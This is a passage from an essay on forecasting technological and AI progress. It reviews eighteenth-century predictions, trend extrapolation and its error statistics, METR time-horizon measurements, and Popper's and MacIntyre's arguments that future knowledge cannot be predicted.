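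He also explained why knowledge would keep growing. He thought that even in the most enlightened countries, barely one in fifty talented people received the education to use their talents. Universal schooling would therefore multiply the number of researchers, which is L in Jones's equation. Condorcet also had an answer to what economists now call the burden of knowledge. As facts accumulate, people find general rules that summarise them, so discoveries that once took a genius become easy enough to teach to anyone. Someone who left school in the 1790s, he pointed out, could know more mathematics than Newton had. This simplification is real, and schools now teach the calculus that Newton invented, but the rising age at which inventors get their first patents suggests that it has not kept up with the growth of knowledge.

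Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, credits him with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. The mathematics comes from Condorcet's 1785 work on voting. If people judge independently whether a statement is true, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the majority is more likely to be right as more people vote. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Prasad turns this into a loop in which better collective judgement improves education and medicine, which make individuals better informed and the population larger, and this improves collective judgement again.

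The loop is a reasonable reading of what Condorcet hoped for, but a poor model of explosive growth. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the curve flattens as it nears certainty, as logistic growth does near its ceiling. The theorem also has no time variable, and it is about choosing between "true" and "false" for a statement that somebody has already thought of. Condorcet deserves credit for describing, in words, how science and education speed each other up, but the rest is largely Prasad's reconstruction.

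Benjamin Franklin made a more casual forecast in a letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley on 8 February 1780. He regretted having been born so soon, because nobody could imagine how much power over matter people would have in a thousand years. He still suggested that people might learn to remove the gravity from large masses to make them easier to transport, that farms might double their produce with less labour, and that medicine might prevent or cure every disease, including old age.

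The third forecaster was a novelist. In Louis-Sébastien Mercier's *Deux mille quatre cent quarante* (1771), a Parisian falls asleep and wakes in 2440. The Bastille is gone, Versailles is in ruins, and a monument honours the Black leader who freed the slaves of the New World. The streets are clean and the king is modest. People still travel on foot or by horse and carriage.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Result by 2026 |
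|---|---|---|
| The American colonies become independent | Condorcet | Right, for most of them by 1825 |
| The slave trade from Africa ends | Condorcet | Right, but not for the reason he gave |
| Farms produce more food on less land | Condorcet | Right |
| Harvests at least double | Franklin | Right, about 800 years early |
| Pensions support the old, widows and orphans | Condorcet | Right in rich countries |
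| Women have the same rights as men | Condorcet | Right in law in many countries |
| People choose to have fewer children | Condorcet | Right |
| The Bastille disappears | Mercier | Right within 18 years |
| Contagious disease comes to an end | Condorcet | Wrong so far, except for smallpox |
| Large masses lose their gravity | Franklin | Wrong, though aircraft carry heavy loads |
| War comes to seem as shameful as murder | Condorcet | Wrong |
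| Tyrants and priests exist only in history and on the stage | Condorcet | Wrong |
| A universal language makes error almost impossible | Condorcet | Wrong |
| France gives up foreign trade | Mercier | Wrong |

None of the three foresaw power stations, computers, nuclear weapons or a climate warmed by burning coal. They didn't foresee photography either, but in 1760 another French novelist, Tiphaigne de la Roche, described a coated canvas that keeps the image of whatever is in front of it.

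The forecasters did best with things that people already wanted. Everybody in 1780 wanted bigger harvests and longer lives, so a forecaster could expect success without knowing how it would happen. Abolitionists and governments ended the slave trade, not the sugar plantations in Africa that Condorcet thought would end it. Franklin had the wrong idea about gravity, but less than four years later he watched men rise over Paris in a balloon. The forecasters missed what nobody was yet trying to achieve. Nobody in 1780 could have wanted or predicted a nuclear weapon without first making some of the discoveries that led to it. Karl Popper made a similar argument about future knowledge.

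This record probably makes eighteenth-century forecasting look better than it was. These three forecasters are famous optimists, and their vaguer sentences are easy to match to later events. Condorcet's list was also a political programme, and people who shared its aims spent the next two centuries trying to achieve them. But Franklin was looking a thousand years ahead and Mercier almost seven hundred, so some of their failed predictions may still come true.

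Even so, one of Condorcet's forecasts is impressive. He asked whether the population would eventually outgrow its food supply. He thought the date was remote, and that nobody could say what would happen then, because people would have "knowledge that we cannot even imagine", in a modern translation. But if a limit did come, he expected people to have fewer children, because they would see that they owed future children happiness and not mere existence. Thomas Malthus wrote his 1798 essay on population partly to refute him. In the twentieth century, people did choose smaller families, and von Foerster's formula, which was fitted to two thousand years of data, failed as a result. Condorcet had foreseen the change by reasoning about what parents would want. He was less accurate about the cause, since he mainly credited the decline of superstition and did not mention falling child mortality.

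### Whether daily life still changes faster

Urban believes the acceleration is visible within a single lifetime. In the film *Back to the Future*, a teenager from 1985 visits 1955 and finds the televisions, prices and slang strange. Urban argues that a teenager from 2015 would be much more out of place in 1985, without the internet or a mobile phone.

The economist Robert Gordon comes close to the opposite conclusion in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In 1870 no American home had electric light and very few had running water. Women carried water in and waste out, families heated their homes with wood or coal, and horses filled the streets. By 1940 most city homes had electricity, running water and an indoor toilet, and many families had a refrigerator, a telephone and a car. Someone from today could live in a city flat of 1940 with some annoyance, but someone from 1940 would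 have found life in 1870 exhausting. In an earlier paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), Gordon asked readers whether they would rather keep the technology of 2002, along with running water and indoor toilets, or have everything invented since 2002 but fetch their water from outside. He found that people chose the first option.

He supports the comparison with figures showing that total factor productivity in the United States grew only about a third as fast after 1970 as it had between 1920 and 1970. If shock depends on how much everyday life has changed, the years from 1870 to 1940 would have covered most of a DPU for an American, and the next seventy years would have added less. The time needed for a DPU would then have stopped shrinking before Urban's story ends.

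One reply is that Gordon describes a single rich country. Most of the world's people got electricity, clean water and telephones after 1940, and many of them after 1990. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 today. For a family in rural China, life changed far more in the second period than in the first. This is an important correction to claims about human life in general, but it describes old inventions reaching new places, so it does not show that people are inventing faster.

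Another reply is that economic statistics miss free digital goods. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various online services. For search engines, the median answer was about $17,500 a year, almost none of which counts towards output. But the statistics also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, such as the hours that running water saved. And the economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that slower productivity growth since 2004 had cost the United States about $2.7 trillion a year by 2015, and concluded that unmeasured digital services could account for only a small part of that loss.

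The economic historian Joel Mokyr raises a different objection, arguing that science advances when its instruments improve, and that computers and gene sequencing have given researchers much better instruments than they had in 1940. He may well be right, and Gordon's record, which ends before the first capable chatbots, can't be used to predict what AI will do. But the record is evidence against Urban's claim that each generation up to 2015 saw more change than the one before.

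### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, presents a more careful thought experiment that needs no time machine. It compresses the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this imagined decade, the first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

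MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that AI will probably speed up the next hundred years of progress in this way. Human research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into new technology, grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run such systems grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year. This growth matters little while AI does only a small part of the research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

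Using a model like Jones's equation, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that research effort must rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 4 per cent a year, effort grows 50-fold in a century. Doing the same research in a tenth of the time requires a further tenfold increase, or 500-fold in total. The required increase is a little higher because the decade begins at today's speed.

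In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI research effort rises only fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their model, that would produce more than three hundred years of progress. They first estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires about a 1,000-fold increase in research effort, then raise this to 10,000-fold because more thinking cannot easily replace laboratory equipment, slow experiments and drug trials. The increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down.

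AI researchers are divided about speed-ups of this size. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that the argument is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest step. If the slow parts of research set the pace, extra thinking may hardly help. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth even if medicine stood still. This brings back the problem of how to weigh one kind of progress against another. A century of new mathematics in ten years would be extraordinary, but it would not leave a president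 only 20 minutes to avert a nuclear war, because the events that make the compressed decade frightening came from things that people had to build and test.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison is about time, and it would work just as well if everyone understood every invention perfectly. People understood fission, radar and the transistor when these arrived, because people had worked them out. If all of history ran ten times faster, including human thought, nothing would change except the dates. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people and institutions do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse put this another way by imagining that the century took its normal hundred years, but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the talks over Cuba, wrote that if the group had had to decide within twenty-four hours, it would probably have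 chosen a much riskier course. He and his colleagues already understood nuclear missiles, but they needed the extra days to argue about what to do.

The twentieth century offers no evidence about whether people could follow a century of discoveries made by machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse do think prediction would fail, as it would have failed for governments in 1925. They therefore favour preparations that do not depend on knowing which inventions will come. One of their proposals is for governments to agree in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

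## What the extension of a trend can show

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in ten years relies on extending trends in the cost of AI and the supply of computing power. Such extrapolation is reasonable if the numbers measure the same thing throughout, the causes of the trend persist, and the forecast covers a period not much longer than the existing record.

In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams took coal output, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, as a measure of progress in general. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, he later applied the same law of growth to human thought and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But coal output had never measured thought, and its own growth slowed as people turned to oil and gas. It grew about tenfold between 1900 and 2025, whereas doubling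 every ten years would have multiplied it almost 6,000-fold.

### Forecasts tested on past data

Researchers can test extrapolation on past data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They chose a date in the past, fitted a formula to the data from before it, and compared the formula's forecasts with what happened next.

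Of the six formulas tested, Wright's law forecast costs best, with a generalised Moore's law close behind. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has costs falling by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. The generalised Moore's law has them falling by a constant percentage each year. Moore's law also held outside computing, for products such as beer and gas pipelines, though their costs fell more slowly.

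The two laws performed so similarly because production itself usually grew exponentially. If production doubles every five years and costs halve every ten, each doubling of production cuts costs by 29 per cent, and both laws describe the same curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law gave a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. But under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, regardless of what anyone does, while under Wright's law, they fall because people make more and learn from it. A forecaster can't tell which is true until production stops growing exponentially, which is also when the choice between them starts to affect the forecast.

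These tests support the fairly narrow claim that once a technology has been getting cheaper, it will probably continue to do so for a while; many technologies never start getting cheaper. Nagy and his co-authors used only technologies whose unit had stayed the same for at least ten years. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), a later study of 66 technologies, dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity.

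### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how much confidence to place in a forecast. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks accumulate, because each one shifts the starting point for every later year.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the average from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. New shocks will accumulate over those years and contribute σ²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated slope is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by τ, which adds σ²τ²/m. Together these give

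variance = σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

A further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for σ also being an estimate. This factor is close to 1 when the record is long.

The two terms in the forecast variance are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record. When it is three times as long, uncertainty about the slope accounts for three-quarters of the variance, even if the trend never changes.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of solar modules fell by about 10 per cent a year over 33 yearly changes, with σ = 0.15, and reached $0.82 per watt in 2013. For 2030, τ is 17, so τ + τ²/m is 17 + 8.8 = 25.8, or 27.5 after the small correction. The square root is 5.2, and multiplying by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.79 in the logarithm of the price. The trend forecast for 2030 is therefore 15 cents per watt, give or take a factor of e^0.79 = 2.2.

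| Years ahead | Part from new shocks | Part from the slope | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | factor of 1.5 |
| 17 | 17 | 8.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | factor of 3.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 303 | factor of 22 |

When Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, the errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the typical error for 2030 to a factor of 2.8 and puts the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. By 2024 modules cost around 10 cents, compared with 27 cents on the trend line, which is a slightly larger error than usual.

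Nobody has tested the last row of the table. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though they had less data there. They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to do so more erratically. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, and its yearly shocks were about 40 times as large as those for milk. If AI is like the other technologies, its rapid improvement is a reason to expect larger forecasting errors.

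Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about the future of AI rest on beliefs about history that science cannot settle, including beliefs about how far ahead one can sensibly predict. This is fair for Kurzweil's forecast for 2099, but too strong for the next ten or twenty years, for which hindcasts provide evidence. They also suggested in early 2025 that progress derived from AI might soon slow as easy innovations ran out and models learned from their own output. Measurements of AI showed no sign of this by late 2026.

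They argue more convincingly that belief in a trend can keep it going. If companies and governments are convinced that advanced AI is inevitable, they will race to build it first. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that chip manufacturers similarly planned their research around Moore's law. A trend sustained this way may last as long as investors believe in it, and may end suddenly when they stop.

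### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

Early on, the ceiling of a logistic curve shows only as a small gap between the curve and the exponential it resembled at the start. When the curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, its height is 1 − f times that of the exponential. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, it is therefore only 10 per cent below the exponential.

Measuring that gap also requires an accurate early growth rate. If the estimated rate is 1.4 per cent too high (7.1 per cent a year instead of 7, for example), the projected exponential will be 10 per cent too high after ten doublings, and a forecaster will infer a ceiling that does not exist. Even if the rate is exactly right, a gap measured at 10 per cent, plus or minus 5 percentage points, puts the ceiling anywhere between 7 and 20 times the present level.

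The warning time is also short. If f is the fraction of the ceiling reached, the ratio f/(1 − f) doubles in every early doubling time. It rises from 1/9 at 10 per cent of the ceiling to 9 at 90 per cent, an 81-fold increase that takes 6.3 doublings. A technology that initially doubles every two years therefore goes from a barely visible slowdown to near-stagnation in under 13 years. One that initially doubles every four months does so in about two years.

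People who fit S-curves also have trouble predicting where growth will level off. In 2005, when roughly two-thirds of Americans were already online, Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini later put American use at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional, but this was an easy case because most of the growth had already happened and a share of the population cannot exceed 100 per cent.

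Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to AI in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* They counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted a sum of logistic curves, one for each of three waves of research. In their fit, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

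The curve matches past growth almost perfectly, but this does not establish where growth will stop. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them. These curves also fit the data very well, and together they give nearly the same number of systems in 2023 as the overall curve, about 770. Yet their ceilings add up to roughly 1,260 systems, while the overall curve levels off at about 1,740, almost 40 per cent higher.

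A close fit is weak evidence when the formula has ten adjustable constants. Nagy and his co-authors tested six formulas, and one that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Jin and colleagues compared their dates with those from other data, such as the number of AI preprints, but did not hold back data from later years to test whether the curve would have predicted them.

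Their measure is also a count of systems, so a 1950s game-playing program counts as much as a model that writes most of a company's code. The three waves have ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. If a fourth wave were larger still, the total would continue to accelerate, much as Kurzweil expects when one technology takes over from another. The forecast holds only if no such wave arrives, and a fit to the first three cannot show whether one will.

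Physics sets some limits on the growth of computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that limit, his "ultimate laptop" would have to turn its whole mass into energy, and it would run at around a billion degrees. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2004 that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much energy any civilisation can collect, and that Moore's law could not last more than about 600 years.

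Neither limit helps to forecast the coming century. If a kilogram of today's hardware performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it is about 120 doublings below Lloyd's limit, which would take 240 years at one doubling every two years. Present computing power is then around 10⁻³⁶ of the limit, and a forecaster would have to detect a departure from exponential growth of about the same proportion. Money will probably run out sooner. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, a factory that costs $20 billion today would cost more than the world's entire annual output in about 60 years, even if the economy grew by 3 per cent a year.

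### Measuring AI in human hours

Progress in solar modules can be measured by the price per watt. AI has no measure that simple, and developers keep replacing its tests as models learn to pass them. Second Thoughts pointed out in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that nobody can forecast AI scores for 2035 because nobody has yet written a test hard enough for that year's systems.

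METR uses human working time as a common scale. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

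In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time on this larger set depends on where the data begin. The last column of the table below shows when the horizon, starting from Opus 4.6, would reach 2,000 hours, about one working year.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
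| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold | early 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | autumn 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | late 2027 |

Farmer and Lafond's results imply that a forecast should use the longest record available, but only if the process has stayed the same. If companies found a better way to train models in 2024, the older data describe a process that no longer exists. The choice of row therefore depends on what caused the faster growth, which the curve does not show. Even the longest row covers only about seven years, so in Farmer and Lafond's model, error in the estimated slope would be the main source of uncertainty in a forecast beyond 2033.

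The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that the best models could solve almost all of even the larger set of tasks. In its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

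How much these problems matter depends on whether one wants the level of the horizon or its rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than METR reports.

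A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the bottom of this range and o1 was just past the top, which may have made progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. This cannot explain the later growth from o1 to Opus 4.6, when the horizon rose 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every 100 days.

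Critics care more about what the tasks leave out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed too few people and recruited them from its own circles. He also cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every METR task, none requires negotiating with anyone, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with OpenAI's published figures on real research tasks inside the company. The length of the tasks that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart had implied.

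METR responded to part of this in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The trend on coding tasks is therefore poor evidence about how soon AI will be good at deciding what to research.

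### Straight on one scale, exponential on another

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives models more credit for passing harder benchmarks, and it does not use the time humans take on tasks. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 it has risen almost linearly, by around 14 points a year.

The same models improve exponentially when measured in human hours and linearly when measured in index points. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, each doubling of METR's time horizon corresponded to a little over four index points. Neither scale is the true one, which is the same problem as with premise 1.

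It is more useful to ask whether progress has recently sped up, because a change in pace should show up on both scales. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November on the company's own version of the index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research, the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

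The bend depends on data that outsiders cannot check. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The faster pace has lasted only a year, a very short record to extrapolate from. METR looked twelve months ahead and saw no major obstacle, but said it was not confident even about that.

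### Where human scales run out

Even a perfect record of METR's horizon could not be extended indefinitely, because the horizon is measured by the time a person needs to complete a task. If it kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 80,000 hours, a full working life, in about 2030. By early 2035 it would be 1.6 billion hours, or 800,000 working years.

It is hard to say what that number means, because no single person could do such a task. One could count the work of teams instead, since a company with 100,000 employees puts in 800,000 working years in eight years. But an hour of teamwork is not equivalent to an hour of one person's work. If a novelist can write a book in 800 hours, 800 novelists still cannot write it in one hour. Some tasks become easy when many people share them and others do not, so tasks that take the same total hours can differ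 greatly in difficulty.

Some tasks have no human completion time. No known amount of thinking time would let an unaided person beat the best chess programs, so the programs' time horizon in chess is undefined rather than very long. METR already has a mild version of this problem, because it uses estimated times for tasks that none of its human testers completed. As the tasks become longer, more of the scale will consist of estimates.

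Practical problems with measurement arise earlier. To time three people on a task that takes a working year, METR would have to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work, or $600,000 at $100 an hour. Thirty tasks would cost $18 million. The results would also take a year to arrive, and if capability by this measure doubled every four months, models would be eight times as capable by then.

Tests with human-written questions have a similar limit. Once a model answers every question correctly, its score stops rising, whether it is slightly or vastly better than the people who wrote the test. A combined scale such as the Epoch index also cannot rank systems that pass every test in it. The index delays this by adding harder benchmarks, but somebody has to write those and know the right answers.

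In the argument from accelerating progress, a trend measured in human hours can support a forecast of when AI will match people at certain tasks, but not of how far it will go beyond them. Extending the line past that point has no defined meaning until someone builds another scale and shows how it connects to the old one. This is a limit of the scale, and it gives no reason to think that AI will stop at human level.

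### Scales that do not need people

Unsolved problems are one possible measure of ability beyond the human range. People can often check a proof that they couldn't find themselves, and a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. An AI that settled a famous conjecture would have shown an ability that no human had. But these problems do not form a scale, because nobody knows how hard they are until someone solves them. Some remain unsolved for centuries and need whole new branches of mathematics, while others turn out to have a short proof that everyone missed. Counting solutions would also favour mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, over the judgement tasks on which the models METR tested did poorly.

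Contests between systems work better as a scale. In chess, Elo ratings measure how often one player beats another. A lead of d points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a player 400 points ahead should score about 91 per cent. The highest human rating ever reached is 2,882, and lists for chess programs now go beyond 3,600. The programs earn those ratings against each other, so the scale continues without human players. It still measures only who wins, so a forecast that AI will gain another 1,000 points can't be used to predict whether it will cure cancer. The scale can also run out. The best programs draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, so organisers give them lopsided openings to get decisive games.

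Economic measures have the advantage that people care about them directly. Between 1956 and 2013, the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell about 2,330-fold, and a watt meant the same thing in both years. A forecaster could likewise follow the price of a tonne of steel or the number of years people live, however clever the machines responsible became. These figures lag behind technical advances, as the executives who saw no effect of AI on productivity illustrate, and they also depend on laws and on how quickly businesses change. Changes in quality also make prices hard to compare. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which improved so much that the price of "a television" no longer refers to the same thing. A price index can adjust for gradual changes like that, but a drug that nobody has invented yet has no current price to compare with a future one.

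## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Forecasters cannot price a drug that nobody has invented, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought that this kind of ignorance makes the whole course of history unpredictable. He summarised the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
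3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper was arguing against historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws or trends that people can discover and use to predict its course. One of his main examples was Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to give way to socialism. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained in *Historical Laws* that Popper's picture of historicism was selective. Whether or not that picture is fair to Marx, it fits Kurzweil, who applies his law of accelerating returns to all of evolution and uses it to predict the dates of future events.

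Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge influences history. Popper noted that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to accept this. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, uses Malthus to illustrate why this influence would make history unpredictable. Malthus predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. Condorcet did not know these things either, but his forecasts of bigger harvests and smaller families were right. Popper himself made an exception for conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

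### Predicting one's own results

Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since someone who knew today what science will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. He admitted that this is not a proof, and referred readers to a longer argument he had published in 1950. It concludes that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would work out the answer only after the event. Popper also applied this to groups of predictors, concluding that a whole society cannot foresee what it will later know.

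If a computer needs an hour to finish a calculation, predicting the answer by running a copy of the program first would also take an hour. But some features of an answer can be found much sooner. Before multiplying 3,847 by 2,915, anyone can see that the result will end in 5 and lie between 6 million and 12 million, although finding the exact answer, 11,214,005, takes longer. So even if Popper's proof succeeds, it rules out only complete self-prediction. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) describes his claim as the impossibility of completely predicting the growth of knowledge from within the world.

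The proof may not succeed. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in Popper's 1950 work and consider none fully convincing. Two rest roughly on the claim that a physical machine cannot contain a complete description of itself, including its own act of describing. Rummens and Cuypers treat this as a limit on how much information a machine can store, and they want a result that applies however powerful the machine is.

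The remaining argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build the computer to return an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and the computer could then predict that message.

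Most forecasters can ignore this dispute, because someone who gives a 30 per cent chance of a commercial fusion power station by 2050 is not claiming to be certain, or to know everything that physicists will know by then.

### The wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used a simpler argument, which he credited to Popper. In his example, one person in the Stone Age predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When the other asks what a wheel is, the first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody can invent the wheel any more because he has just done so. To predict an invention, one has to describe it, and describing a radically new concept amounts to inventing it.

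MacIntyre also argued from mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula, whether it is provable. MacIntyre inferred that no program could pick out formulas that mathematicians have not yet proved but will prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church ruled out only a procedure that is right about every formula, and MacIntyre's program would only have to identify some of the formulas that will be proved. A mathematician without a proof of a conjecture can still reasonably expect someone to prove it within a decade if a colleague has just proved a closely related one.

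MacIntyre himself also noted that if radical innovations are unpredictable, he could not rule out that one of them would be a method for predicting innovations. He answered that he had no logical proof against this but could not make sense of the suggestion.

MacIntyre had defended a broader conclusion in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), arguing that scientific explanation in the social sciences must fail because their subject matter is not predictable in the right way. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, which would rule out any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's position but thought the unpredictability had a deeper source in how people's understanding of themselves partly makes human events what they are. For example, a strike depends on the idea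 of refusing work together to win a demand, so nobody could have predicted one before people had that idea.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a claim about the future that follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy purports to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse, but a description of the economy in 2100 is a prophecy because it depends on discoveries that people will make in the meantime. Deutsch points out that people in 1900 had no idea of nuclear power, so they could not have given it any probability, even a low one.

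The argument also applies to pessimistic predictions. Deutsch recalls a warning from the 1970s that colour television was unsustainable because the world would run out of europium, the element that made the red in the screens. The warning rested on the assumption that nobody would find another way to make a screen. People who say that progress must stop because nobody knows how to continue make the same assumption.

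### Forecasts that name no technique

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments are about the content of discoveries, but a forecaster can predict their number, cost or speed without saying what they will be. In 1975, for example, a forecaster could have predicted that the number of transistors on a processor would double every two years until 2015. Leading processors had about 5,000 transistors in the mid-1970s, and twenty doublings multiply that by just over a million, which gives about 5 billion for 2015. The largest processors on sale that year had between 5 and 10 billion.

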